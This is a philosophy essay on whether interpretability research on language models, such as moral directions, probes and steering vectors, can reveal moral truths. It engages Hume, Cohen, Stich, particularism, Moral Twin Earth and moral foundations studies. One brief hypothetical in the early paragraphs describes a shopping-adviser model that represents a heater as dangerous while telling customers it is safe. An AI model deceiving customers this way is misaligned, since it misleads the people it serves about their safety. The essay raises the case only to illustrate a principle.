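The argument about the school applies a principle to a fact, and almost any fact can matter to ethics in this way. If it is wrong to cause needless pain, evidence that lobsters feel pain bears on how we may cook them, but it doesn't show that a lobster's nerves contain information about morality.

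The argument about the school doesn't depend on the involvement of the model's moral direction. The model's grammar ratings are enough to support line 1, without anyone looking inside the model. Giving lower marks to stories about dogs would have been just as unfair. Looking inside is mainly useful for fixing the problem. Reversing the moral direction improved Qwen's grammar ratings, so the school might be able to improve its marking the same way.

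More serious applications needn't involve moral concepts either. Suppose a company sells a model as a shopping adviser, and researchers find that the model represents a heater as dangerous while telling customers the heater is safe. The principle that we shouldn't deceive people gives the company a strong reason to withdraw the model. The relevant concept is danger, and the principle would apply even if the model had no concept of wrongness.

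Blame is an exception. Many people think that we can blame someone only if they can tell right from wrong. If that principle covers machines, finding out whether a model has a concept of wrongness and can use it would help us decide whether the model is to blame for a wrong act, but it wouldn't tell us which acts are wrong.

### What nobody can do

George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that "ought implies can" appears to break Hume's rule. If "she ought to do it" entails "she can do it", then "she can't do it" entails "it is not the case that she ought to". This argument goes from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion. It is valid in Russell's logic because the ideal worlds are drawn from the possible ones. If she does it in no possible world, she does it in no ideal world, whichever worlds we count as ideal, so the "unless" clause applies.

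Not everyone accepts the principle. A man who has gambled away the money he borrowed can't repay it, but perhaps he still ought to. Anyone who thinks so will want the principle stated as a premise, not built into the logic.

In ethics, philosophers mostly use the principle with facts about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* explains that we might dismiss a moral theory that relies on motives or capacities people cannot have. Showing that people seldom live up to a theory isn't enough, since they may be behaving badly.

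Facts about models are harder to use in this way, because a limit on what Qwen can do isn't a limit on what people can do. But they could affect what duties developers have. If Cho and colleagues' trouble with ablation meant that nobody could remove moral information from a model, no developer could have a duty to remove it. One method failing in a few models doesn't show that, and even if removal were impossible, the developer could still have a duty not to release the model. The same reasoning would apply to a model's knowledge of chemistry, so it doesn't depend on the information being moral.

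### Cohen on facts and principles

If bridge premises contain the normative content, could a further finding support them? The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that principles supported by facts ultimately depend on principles that facts don't support. Ronzoni and Valentini explain his argument with his own example in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. Someone believes that we should keep our promises because people can safely pursue their projects only when promises are kept. That fact presumably supports keeping promises because we ought to help people pursue their projects. This principle may depend on another fact, such as that people need projects to be happy, but that fact matters only if we ought to promote happiness.

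Cohen thought the sequence must end. Few people would accept that there are infinitely many principles, and someone whose reasons went on forever wouldn't know why they held the principles they did. It can't end with a fact, because we could always ask why that fact matters. So it ends with a principle that doesn't depend on any facts. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) describes each step toward that principle as a move to a more general one.

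The argument's conclusion is only that anyone who thinks facts support principles is committed to some principle that facts don't support. It doesn't show that any of these ultimate principles are true. According to *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, Cohen's target was the dominant view in political philosophy, that facts such as facts about human psychology justify even fundamental principles. The argument would apply equally to anyone hoping to justify fundamental principles with facts about human moral thinking recovered from a language model.

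But Cohen's argument is about what grounds a principle, and evidence for a principle needn't ground it. A calculator's display is good evidence that 17 × 23 = 391, although the display doesn't make it so. Similarly, a model's verdicts could be evidence for a principle that depends on no facts, if we had good reason to think the model was reliable about such principles.

Constructivists reply instead that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure selects them. In John Rawls's "original position", for example, people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They need general facts about society to choose, so the principles they choose depend on facts. Ronzoni and Valentini accept that Cohen's sequence ends in a principle that doesn't depend on facts, but they say this principle can be about method and needn't directly guide action. They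 propose that, when theorising, we ought not to start from assumptions beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. Since nobody has a compelling argument for or against independent moral facts, we shouldn't rest our principles on such facts, and should look for a procedure that everyone could accept as justified.

Cohen objected that Rawls's procedure already assumes that people are free and equal, which is a substantive moral claim. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that treating people as equals is simply what reason requires when nobody has the authority to settle the matter. But getting from "I can't prove that you are wrong" to "I owe you a justification" seems to require a moral premise. They also admit that they have only sketched how a principle of method could generate principles of action. Even if they are right, their reply doesn't help the optimist much, because a rule against starting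 from what we can't plausibly claim to know would also forbid assuming at the start that a direction in a language model tracks moral facts.

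## Having a moral concept and being right about morality

A direction in a language model might track wrongness itself, or it might only track our concept of wrongness. Water illustrates the difference. English and French speakers have different words for water, but they share a concept of it as the clear, drinkable stuff in rivers. The property is being H2O, and rivers were full of H2O before anyone had a concept of water. Chemistry now provides a theory of what water is, but people had the word and the concept for thousands of years while holding badly mistaken theories, such as that water is an element.

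If moral realists are right, "wrong" is similar, and someone can grasp the concept perfectly yet be mistaken about which acts are wrong. A consequentialist and a deontologist share the concept, which is why they can argue, but they have different theories of what makes acts wrong. A slaveholder who thought it wrong to help a slave escape had the concept too. He could use the word fluently, feel guilty and blame other people, but he was mistaken about which acts are wrong.

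A model's internals can reveal a lot about how people use the word "wrong". Whether they could contain the concept depends on what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main options as mental representations, abilities and "Fregean senses", which are abstract meanings that different thinkers can grasp. If concepts are representations, a direction or feature in the model could be a concept. If they are abilities, the internals contain only the mechanisms that produce the ability. If they are abstract meanings, no part of a model or a brain is a concept, although it might express one. On any of these views, wrongness itself is a property of acts, so it isn't inside the model. A model might well represent the correct theory of wrongness, since someone may have written it down. But it would also represent rival theories, and we would have to choose between them by argument.

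*Learning When Not to Measure* (Rathje, 2024) argues that GPT's success in fields like law and medicine suggests it has "inferred certain emergent normative properties". This wording makes it easy to confuse a concept with the property it refers to. A model can learn the concept of negligence from case reports, but negligence itself is a property of what careless surgeons do. Exam results are evidence only about whether a model has the concept, not about whether it is right about morality, since a model could also pass the bar exam of a country with wicked laws.

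### Definitions and examples

Philosophers since Plato have often studied moral concepts by looking for definitions. In the *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a friend who leaves his weapons with you, goes mad and then wants them back. Everyone agrees that you shouldn't return them, so the definition fails.

Stich argues in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation* (2012, first published in 1993) that this method assumes a theory of the mind. A definition of Plato's kind gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an act to be just. We can test it against cases only if we already know which cases are just. The method makes most sense if we know the conditions tacitly, applying them without being able to state them, and the philosopher only has to make them explicit.

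Stich finds the same assumption in an exercise he used with his students. Most of them thought it was fine to farm pigs for food, but they were horrified by imaginary gourmets who pay couples to produce babies to be eaten. Stich asked for the morally relevant difference, pointing out that an adult pig is more intelligent than a baby. If the students replied that the baby has the potential to become more intelligent, he supposed that the gourmets altered the sperm so that the babies never would. If they replied that the babies are human, he asked whether the gourmets may eat an Icelander if Icelanders turn out to be a separate species. Some students ended up doubting that pigs and babies differ in any way that matters, and a few became vegetarians. Like Socrates, the students were testing each proposed boundary against judgments they had already made.

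Psychologists have found little sign of such tacit definitions in ordinary concepts. People rate an apple as a more typical fruit than a lemon, and a lemon as more typical than a coconut. They also classify the typical fruits faster. If they were checking conditions that every fruit meets, it isn't obvious why they would classify an apple faster than a coconut. Perhaps they compare each item with a prototype, a summary of features common in the category, or with particular examples they remember.

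Stich knew of no studies of moral concepts, so his argument is conditional. If moral concepts resemble the concepts psychologists have studied, the definitions philosophers have been trying to uncover don't exist. Later work hasn't settled the matter. *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts* argues that people sometimes classify moral cases using something more like a small theory, and Machery finds that no current account of concepts explains all the evidence.

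A direction in a language model is much like a prototype. Let *g* be the average activation of the good sentences and *b* the average of the bad ones. A new sentence with activation *h* is closer to *g* than to *b* when |*h − g*|² is less than |*h − b*|². Expanding and cancelling |*h*|² gives *h·(g − b)* > (|*g*|² − |*b*|²)/2. The left side depends only on *h*'s position along the difference-in-means direction, so scoring a sentence on that direction amounts to checking which average it is closer to. In the toy model with averages at (3, 1) and (−1, 1), the boundary falls where the first number is 1, halfway between them.

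Although the researchers make this comparison, the model may be doing something else. Even if a model applied a strict definition of theft, such as taking what belongs to someone else without permission, subtracting averages would still give a direction that separates thefts from purchases. Graded scores wouldn't show which method the model uses either, because people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447 even though they know what an odd number is. A better test would use cases that closely resemble theft but don't meet the definition. For example, an actor who snatches a colleague's bag in a heist film resembles a thief in almost every way, but has permission. If mentioning the permission reverses the model's answer however many other details match, the model is probably using something closer to a definition.

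If the tests showed that a model does rely on similarity to examples, nobody could extract a definition of wrongness from it, but wrongness might still have one. A penguin is a poor example of a bird, but biologists can define birds by their descent, and by that definition a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* treats the long failure to define terms like "knowledge" as a reason to doubt that there are definitions to find. That failure is a stronger reason to doubt that our concepts contain definitions than to doubt that the properties they refer to have them.

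Classifying by similarity would matter more for what we can conclude from a verdict on a strange case. If the students recoil from eating an Icelander because Icelanders resemble their neighbours, their failure to state a general difference between pigs and babies isn't a failure to recover something they know. But Stich's challenge still has force, because we owe a reason for treating two beings very differently, however we classify them. That demand is normative, so a discovery about mental representation can't cancel it. Stich's argument therefore counts more against Plato's search for definitions than against the argument about pigs.

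Stich is more hopeful about a project he takes from John Rawls, who compared our sense of justice to our knowledge of grammar. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and linguists work out the rules from such judgments. If moral judgments also come from rules that we can't introspect, Stich thinks the beginnings of moral philosophy fall within cognitive science. Work on language models could suggest what form the rules take. But a grammar of English describes how English speakers talk, and it doesn't show that French speakers are making mistakes. A grammar of our moral judgments would similarly leave open whether we should trust them.

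### Whether wrong acts have a pattern in common

Stich's students had to accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some way we can describe without moral words. Philosophers call this supervenience. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith show how our verdicts depend on descriptive facts. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it saved a life, and judge it right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again.

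Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that wrong acts must have some descriptive pattern in common, which supervenience alone does not require. We learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to acts we have never met before. If the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, they would give us no guidance about new cases.

Particularists deny this. Jonathan Dancy holds that a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another, so no fixed list of features and weights can determine which acts are right. The fun of an outing is usually a reason to go, but if the outing is to watch a hanging, the fun makes it worse. John McDowell argued that someone who didn't share the concerns behind an evaluative word might be unable to see what unites the things it applies to.

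Dancy answered the argument from learning by pointing to neural networks, which might learn the difference between right and wrong without using moral rules. In 2013 the philosopher Guarini examined a small network of this kind. In each case it received, Jack or Jill killed someone or allowed someone to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences. The network received each case one phrase at a time. Guarini trained it on 59 cases marked permissible or impermissible and tested it on 267 others. When he examined the activations of its 24 internal units, the permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the activations varied most.

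That separation is less impressive than it sounds, since Guarini had trained the network to give 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. The similarities between cases are more interesting, because the training did not specify which cases were alike. One case, killing someone to escape an imposed burden, fell among the impermissible cases. Guarini argues that, with a suitable measure of distance, it was still more similar to the permissible ones, which included letting someone die for the same reason. This could help explain how an analogy between two cases can persuade people to change their verdict on one of them.

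Guarini doesn't think his network supports Dancy. He interprets it as following "contributory" standards, under which killing always counts against an act, though how much depends on the other facts. Still, the cases came from a tiny vocabulary, and Guarini supplied the verdicts, so the network could only recover whatever pattern his verdicts had.

A language model is a harder test, and at first it seems to favour Jackson, Pettit and Smith. It is a finite formula, though it contains billions of numbers, and it calculates a rating for a new act described in neutral words. If the ratings are right in enough new cases, the formula captures something descriptive that wrong acts have in common, even if nobody can put it into words.

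McDowell's supporters can reply that the model learned from text full of evaluation, in which writers called people cruel, brave or petty. McDowell doubted only that someone outside an evaluative outlook could extend its concepts to new cases, and a model trained on our novels and court reports is hardly an outsider. A fair test would be to train a model on text without any evaluation, show it some acts labelled right or wrong, and see whether it could label new ones. This would be very hard to do, because words like "murder", "victim" and "bully" would have to be removed, along with most of what people have written about each other.

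The reply works against the claim that a model has learned what wrongness is from descriptive facts alone, but less well against the claim that there is a pattern, because however the model acquired its formula, the formula now leads from neutral descriptions to verdicts. If the model first classifies an act as cruel and then as wrong, there is also a finite route from the neutral description to "cruel". It is less clear whether models can do this reliably without loaded words, since Kilov and colleagues found in 2025 that performance dropped when they removed such words.

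It is also hard to say what would make the ratings right. Cho and colleagues, for example, compared their models' ratings with people's. If a model generalises well by that standard, then people's verdicts follow a pattern. A particularist could say that the pattern comes from habit, and that the acts that are really wrong don't fit it. Success on flagrant cases proves especially little, because even Aristotle, a possible forefather of particularism, thought that moral generalisations hold "for the most part", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*.

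Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a pattern. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses the term "surveyable" for a standard of limited length and complexity. Nobody could survey a formula with seven billion numbers, or consult it when deciding whether to break a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the strongest defensible particularism as the view that good moral thinking doesn't depend on principles, which are at best crutches. This view could still be true if researchers discovered a pattern too long to state. So a network that generalises gives some support to Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view about patterns but doesn't refute Dancy's view about principles. Interpretability might advance the dispute if researchers could replace a large part of a model's formula with a short rule that gave the same verdicts in new cases.

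### What "wrong" refers to

Some realists think the way people use "wrong" is evidence of what wrongness is. Naturalist realists hold that moral properties are natural properties, which we can investigate much as we investigate water. They don't worry much about Moore's open question argument, because they aren't trying to define the word. Richard Boyd, who developed a version of this view in the 1980s, thought a word refers to the property that causally regulates its use. Roughly, this means that the property tends over time to make what people say about it with the word more accurate. H2O regulated the use of "water" long before chemistry, because people drank it, washed in it and corrected one another about it. Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to sustain each other, such as friendship and autonomy.

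Peter Railton proposed a way for moral facts to affect history. On his account, what is right is roughly what would be rational if we counted everyone's interests equally. When a society neglects some people's interests, those people tend to grow discontented, which puts pressure on the society to change its arrangements and the moral beliefs that support them. If he is right, what justice is partly explains some of what people have written about it.

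If Boyd or Railton is right, the optimist can treat the features of an act that change a model's verdict as clues to what wrongness is, but only as clues. Imagine a model trained on everything people wrote before 1700. By studying its concept of water, we might learn that people counted a liquid as water if it was clear, fell as rain and put out fires. We wouldn't learn that water is H2O, because chemists had to discover that by studying water itself. Similarly, on Boyd's approach, we would have to study the acts themselves to find out what they do to people. The model could at best suggest which effects to look at first.

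Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, considers whether a machine could learn ethics from experience, more as a child does. Infants learn the structure of language with little explicit teaching, by predicting what they will hear and correcting their predictions. By nine months they can infer people's goals from their actions, and by three or four years they question an authority's rules if the rules seem harmful or unfair. Artificial systems have already learned grammar through prediction, and Railton asks whether similar general-purpose learning could let them detect ethically relevant features. Anything that predicts people well has to represent their goals and points of view, so this sensitivity might be difficult to remove without damaging the system's intelligence. He notes that psychopaths, contrary to their popular image, have trouble with attention, self-control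 and foreseeing bad outcomes.

A con artist also needs an excellent grasp of other people's goals. Railton accepts that people with Machiavellian personalities can do well by exploiting a community, but he doubts that they could build one as good at gaining knowledge. He may be right, which would be good news for anyone building such systems. But that wouldn't tell us which features are ethically relevant, and we need to know this before we can say that a system has learned to detect them. A language model also learns differently from the infants Railton describes, who can see for themselves who gets hurt.

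### Two cultures and two models

Boyd's account has a problem if different properties regulate the word "wrong" in different cultures. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this objection in the early 1990s from Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. When an Earthling says "water is H2O" and a Twin Earthling says "water is not H2O", they don't disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

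In Horgan and Timmons's version, known as Moral Twin Earth, the two planets differ in their moral language. We can recast it with two models, each trained on the writings of a different culture. Effects on people's welfare regulate the use of "wrong" in the first culture, and duties to individuals regulate it in the second. Asked about a surgeon who secretly kills one patient and uses the organs to save five, the first model outputs "permissible" and the second outputs "wrong". Researchers trace the two models' directions and find that different features feed into them but their effects are the same. In both models, a low score leads to talk of guilt, blame, apology and punishment.

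On Boyd's account, the first culture's word refers to lowering welfare and the second's refers to breaking a duty. Both verdicts on the surgeon are then true, and the cultures don't disagree, just as people on the two planets don't disagree about water. Horgan and Timmons find this very hard to believe. If people from the two cultures met, they would think they disagreed about whether the surgeon acted wrongly, and it seems they would be right. If they are, the property that regulates the word isn't what the word refers to, and we can't learn what wrongness is by finding out what drives a model's verdicts.

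Janice Dowell replies that our reactions to Moral Twin Earth are poor evidence about meaning, because none of us is a competent speaker of the imaginary language. The version with models is less vulnerable to this reply. Real cultures differ in how much weight they give to duty and welfare, though less neatly than in the thought experiment, and some people are fluent in the languages of two such cultures. If these people translate one culture's word for "wrong" with the other's, knowing what drives the use of each word, they give Horgan and Timmons the kind of evidence that Dowell says is missing.

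Someone could also accept that the words refer to different things and still explain the disagreement. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words, for instance about how they ought to use a word. The two cultures could agree about every effect the surgeon had on welfare and every duty the surgeon broke, and still disagree over whether to send the surgeon to prison. This protects Boyd's theory of reference. But the cultures would want to learn from ethics what to do with the surgeon, and knowing what each of their words refers to wouldn't help with that.

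Other replies are meant to show that both cultures are talking about the same property. David Brink appeals to what speakers intend. If both cultures mean to pick out conduct that people can't justify to one another, their words can refer to the same thing, and one culture can be mistaken about it. Ralph Wedgwood appeals to the role moral words play in deciding what to do, which is close to what the researchers found the two models had in common.

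Either reply might save realism, but neither helps the optimist much. If a shared intention or a shared role fixes what "wrong" refers to, a culture could seriously misapply the word. We could then learn what that culture believes about wrongness from the features that drive a model's verdicts, but we would need some other way to find out whether the belief is true.

### Filling the gaps in a moral record

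Perhaps a model could find a culture's mistakes by detecting which beliefs don't fit with the rest. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar hope about truth in general in a 2024 interview, describing a "relatively simple web of truth" into which lies don't fit. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) accepts that this could work in principle for subjects like geography, but doubts that it works for ethics.

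Queloz illustrates the idea with a noughts-and-crosses grid that contains a single cross. If we know that the cross is in the middle row but not in that row's right-hand square, we can deduce that it isn't in the right-hand column. Truths about places are connected in the same way. A model given a text that places Paris west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris and reject a text that places Paris east of Prague.

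Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which often conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. If they are right, Queloz argues, moral truths don't support each other like this. Suppose a friend asks what we think of a terrible novel they have written. Out of honesty we ought to say that it is terrible, and out of kindness we ought not to. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false and we should give it up. But with the novel, we can act on one consideration without giving up our belief in the other, which survives as regret. So a conflict between moral beliefs needn't be a sign of error, and a model can't rely on conflicts to find errors. Making a model's values consistent could even distort them by removing real conflicts.

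Representing the conflicts openly doesn't solve the problem. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that Sorensen and colleagues designed to do this. For a case like lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates a hundred considerations, discards the irrelevant and repeated ones, and scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support the act. But it learned from data that GPT-4 produced, so its relevance score measures roughly how likely GPT-4 would be to mention a consideration. Its output can remind us of something we overlooked, but if a consideration is missing or misjudged in the data, Kaleido has no web of moral truths from which to correct the error.

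Queloz exaggerates the inconsistency. "Honesty is a reason to tell her" and "kindness is a reason not to" can both be true, just as a house can be attractive because of its garden and unattractive because of its roof. But his argument requires only that we can't deduce from these claims which reason should prevail, and that seems right if pluralism is true.

Even pluralists should accept that ethics is partly systematic. If two cases don't differ in any relevant way, the same verdict applies to both, so a model that has the correct verdict on one can extend it to the other. This is consistent with Queloz's view, since he claims only that moral truth is "at least partly" unsystematic. How far a model can extend verdicts this way depends on how many moral questions resemble ones people have already answered correctly.

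Coherence is a weak test of truth, even where a subject is systematic. Queloz notes that developers can choose between two equally coherent sets of beliefs by treating some especially reliable sources as true. For geography, they could use satellite images. For ethics, they would have to decide whose moral judgment is especially reliable, and slaveholders, for example, would have chosen other slaveholders. This difficulty remains even if pluralism is false.

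Queloz also quotes David Wiggins and Bernard Williams, who thought that moral philosophy isn't a subject "where very much is hidden". Chemistry has a deeper level of reality for a theory to uncover, but they thought anything hidden in ethics is hidden only in a psychological or interpretive sense. Interpretability researchers uncover something hidden in roughly that sense. If Wiggins and Williams are right, these researchers may learn a good deal about how moral thinking works, but there is no hidden moral order for them to find.

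Queloz adds that the less systematic ethics is, the more is left to the person who has to act. An adviser could list every consideration for and against a career in philosophy, and the person would still have to decide which mattered most to them. This is persuasive about careers but less so about slavery, because a slaveholder's sense of what mattered most to him did not settle whether slavery was right.

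### Base models as material for moral philosophy

Queloz doubts that models can go beyond the moral beliefs in their training text, but Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, value that text highly. They argue that the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies it, including impartiality, deserved rewards and a child's complaint about a sibling's larger slice. They describe values as "social objects" with long and contradictory histories, and argue that a base model trained on enough text absorbs these connections, contradictions included. In their view, post-training then "chisels away" at these connections and leaves the values of the people who did the training. They therefore suggest that models without post-training may help us develop our moral philosophy.

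Pock and colleagues imagine a model that finds nothing wrong with "helping a friend spread fake news". Most developers would treat this as a mistake and correct it. Pock and colleagues propose that we might instead read the answer as a sign of a moral outlook that exists in society, perhaps one that puts loyalty to friends first. This is a good reason to examine the answer before correcting it. But the existence of such an outlook doesn't show that helping a friend spread fake news is acceptable, and the developers may still be right that it isn't.

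Their argument holds only if the model faithfully represents the society it learned from, which is an empirical question. They acknowledge that training data can be unrepresentative, and that cultures with strong oral traditions may be lost among the many other voices. A base model might therefore have a rich concept of fairness that leaves out some people's idea of it entirely. They don't measure how much is missing.

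The argument also relies on the metaethical premise that values are only social objects. If that is true, a model that represents those objects has represented all there is to values. A moral realist would reply that fairness is distinct from society's concept of it. Pock and colleagues sometimes seem to need this distinction, since they describe society as a whole as unfair and unjust. A base model has learned from people who agree with that description and from people who deny it, and its grasp of the concept doesn't show which of them to believe. Pock and colleagues accept that we need normative arguments to decide which values to train a model towards, and they conclude more modestly that base models could help us understand descriptively what human values are.

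That could still be useful to a philosopher. Someone working on fair wages might use a base model to recover a forgotten objection, and would then have to work out whether it was a good one.

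## One kind of goodness or several

Philosophers disagree about whether fairness, in wages for example, matters in itself or only because unfairness makes people's lives worse. Value monists think there is one basic kind of value. John Stuart Mill, for example, held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so for him an unfair wage is bad because it makes people less happy. Value pluralists think there are several basic values that don't reduce to one. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that we have separate duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, distribute goods justly, help others, improve ourselves and avoid doing harm. He thought no formula ranks these duties when they conflict, so we have to judge each case.

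Moore is harder to classify. He thought things as different as friendship and the enjoyment of beauty are good in themselves, which sounds pluralist. But he also thought they share one simple property, goodness, and that the right act is the one that produces the most of it. So asking whether there is one kind of goodness or several can mean asking how many kinds of things are good in themselves, or whether they all share the same property of goodness.

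Psychologists have a similar-sounding dispute about how people make moral judgments. According to moral foundations theory, people respond to several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty. According to harm-based accounts, such as Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, these judgments depend largely on perceiving that one person has harmed another. On such an account, someone who condemns a private flag burning perceives a victim, perhaps the nation.

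Taking a side in this dispute among psychologists doesn't commit anyone to a position in ethics. Mill could accept that people have five moral foundations and still say that loyalty and sanctity matter only when they make people happier. If people condemn broken promises only when they sense harm, Ross could say they are overlooking a reason that doesn't depend on harm. Several studies now report that language models treat moral concerns as distinct, or as versions of one thing, but even a perfect result would bear first on the psychologists' dispute.

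### Moral foundations inside models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* starts from one-sentence scenarios psychologists wrote to illustrate each moral foundation. In one scenario for care, a man snickers at a bald cancer patient. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to expand the set to about 200 scenarios per foundation and added a similar number about breaches of social convention. For each foundation, they computed the difference-in-means direction between its scenarios and the conventional breaches, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

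In all seven base models, and for all five foundations, the labelled posts scored higher on average than posts without moral content. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where each gap was widest. The study calls the foundations "highly separable", which seems too strong. If we drew one post about authority and one non-moral post at random, and guessed that the higher-scoring post was the one about authority, we would be right 61% of the time in the typical base model, compared with 50% by chance. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate, and for loyalty the figure is 56%.

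In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering the model along the foundation's direction shifted its answers to a questionnaire about that foundation roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology, in ways that match known correlations between the foundations and ideology in people.

The foundations did not fall into the groups that moral foundations theory predicts. The theory puts care with fairness, because both protect individuals, and puts loyalty, authority and sanctity together, because they bind groups. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from all the other foundations in 12 of the 14 as well. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart in every model. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards compliance, and they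 write in an appendix that the results "should not be read as a direct test" of the theory as an account of human thinking. Yet in their conclusion they claim "computational support for pluralist frameworks". These positions are hard to reconcile, because the separation of care from sanctity can support the theory only if the near-collapse of loyalty into authority can also count against it.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* used a different method on three models from the OLMo family. It trained six probes, one for each foundation including liberty, to distinguish 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. Each probe gives a direction, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. If all six probes had detected the same "this is moral" signal, their cosines would be near 1,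 but the average in the smallest model was 0.26.

If every pair of the six directions had a cosine of exactly 0.26, the share of each direction's squared length along their common axis would be (1 + 5 × 0.26)/6, or about 38%. If the directions were all at right angles to each other, the share would be 1/6, or about 17%. The foundations therefore have something in common but are far from identical.

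For comparison, the study trained six probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so the moral probes share something that these don't. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because care and loyalty are both kinds of moral concern, while tense and topic don't belong to any particular category together. Probes for six different sports would probably have something in common too. Moral sentences also tend to be upsetting, and the study lists a control to separate moral content from emotional content as work still to be done.

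The study also looked for the theory's two groups and found no sign of them, but its test was too weak to have confirmed them. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted division had fitted best, the *p*-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted division never ranked higher than fourth. When an algorithm clustered the larger model's activations for moral sentences without using the foundation labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 at best on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So a trained probe can distinguish care from fairness, but this distinction isn't the main way in which the model's activations differ.

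Both studies found loyalty and authority close together, but their results for sanctity differ. Sanctity stood apart in most of the 14 models, whereas in OLMo it was most often grouped with care. The studies used different models, texts and measures, any of which might explain the difference. A pluralist who wanted to count basic values by counting directions would first have to decide which study's results to rely on.

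### Ethical theories inside models

A deontologist and a consequentialist can share concerns such as care and loyalty. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) looked for the theories themselves. They used the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate question sets for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense. In six models, they trained a probe to predict the right answers in one set and then tested it on the others. If a model had only a single good–bad dimension, a probe trained on any set should work on all of them. In Llama 3.3 70B, the deontology probe correctly answered 67% of the virtue questions, where guessing would get 50%, but the common-sense probe correctly answered only 51% of the justice questions.

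The researchers think this rules out a single dimension. But when they later reworded the questions without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions correlated poorly with their predictions for the originals. The probes had evidently learned something about how each set was written. Steering a model along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its answers more accurate. A probe that fails on the justice questions might therefore be failing because those questions are written differently, in which case we would learn very little about justice from the failure.

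*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a middle position, based on 13 models and six moral systems. Each system has its own direction, but all the directions lie in a small shared region that the study calls an "endorsement subspace". Intervening with one system's direction can have a similar effect to intervening with another's, though this works better for some pairs than others. The models seem to represent Kantian and utilitarian approval differently but use them in much the same way.

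In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) separated the framing of a moral question from its answer. Half the questions asked whether an act was acceptable given some rule, and half asked whether it was acceptable given the outcomes. Within each half, the right answer was "acceptable" as often as not. In Qwen2.5 7B, one direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the answer, while another correlated at 0.86 with the answer and 0.02 with the framing. Two other models gave similar results.

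Rules and consequences are opposite ends of one direction, and a second direction tracks the verdict under both framings. This fits the idea of a shared endorsement subspace quite well. Some of the independence between the two directions comes from the study's design, because framing and verdict are balanced against each other, so information about the verdict doesn't help a probe predict the framing.

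Wording is a problem here too. On 32 new questions, Shi's probe identified the framing 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search was right 75% of the time. The probe did little better than chance on one part of ETHICS because both framings used nearly the same words. A typical item in that part asks whether itchy towels excuse someone from folding them. Shi writes that such a model "has distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

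In the most demanding test, Xu and Sun (*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, 2026) compared act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the welfare it produces, with Kantian ethics. Kantian ethics requires us to act only on principles that everyone could consistently adopt, and never to treat people merely as means (*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, 2026). A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, but for different reasons, and they disagree when a lie would save a life.

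Xu and Sun recorded three models' activations under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons, and under instructions to reason as a Kantian or as a utilitarian. They subtracted the neutral activations from each of the other two sets to get a steering vector for each theory. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. Instructing the models to use a theory raised its score and lowered the other's, shifting the balance between them by 0.75 to 1 point. But the two steering vectors had almost the same effect. Their scores differed by a few hundredths at most, and sometimes the answers were identical word for word.

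The geometry suggests why. We can write the Kantian vector as *v*ₖ = *s* + *d* and the utilitarian vector as *v*ᵤ = *s* − *d*, where *s* is what they share and *d* is half the difference between them. In these models, *d* made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some unnamed ethical framework. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective also had a shared part, which pointed in a similar direction to *s* (cosine of about 0.7). So *s* looks more like a request to reason within some framework than a common core of ethics.

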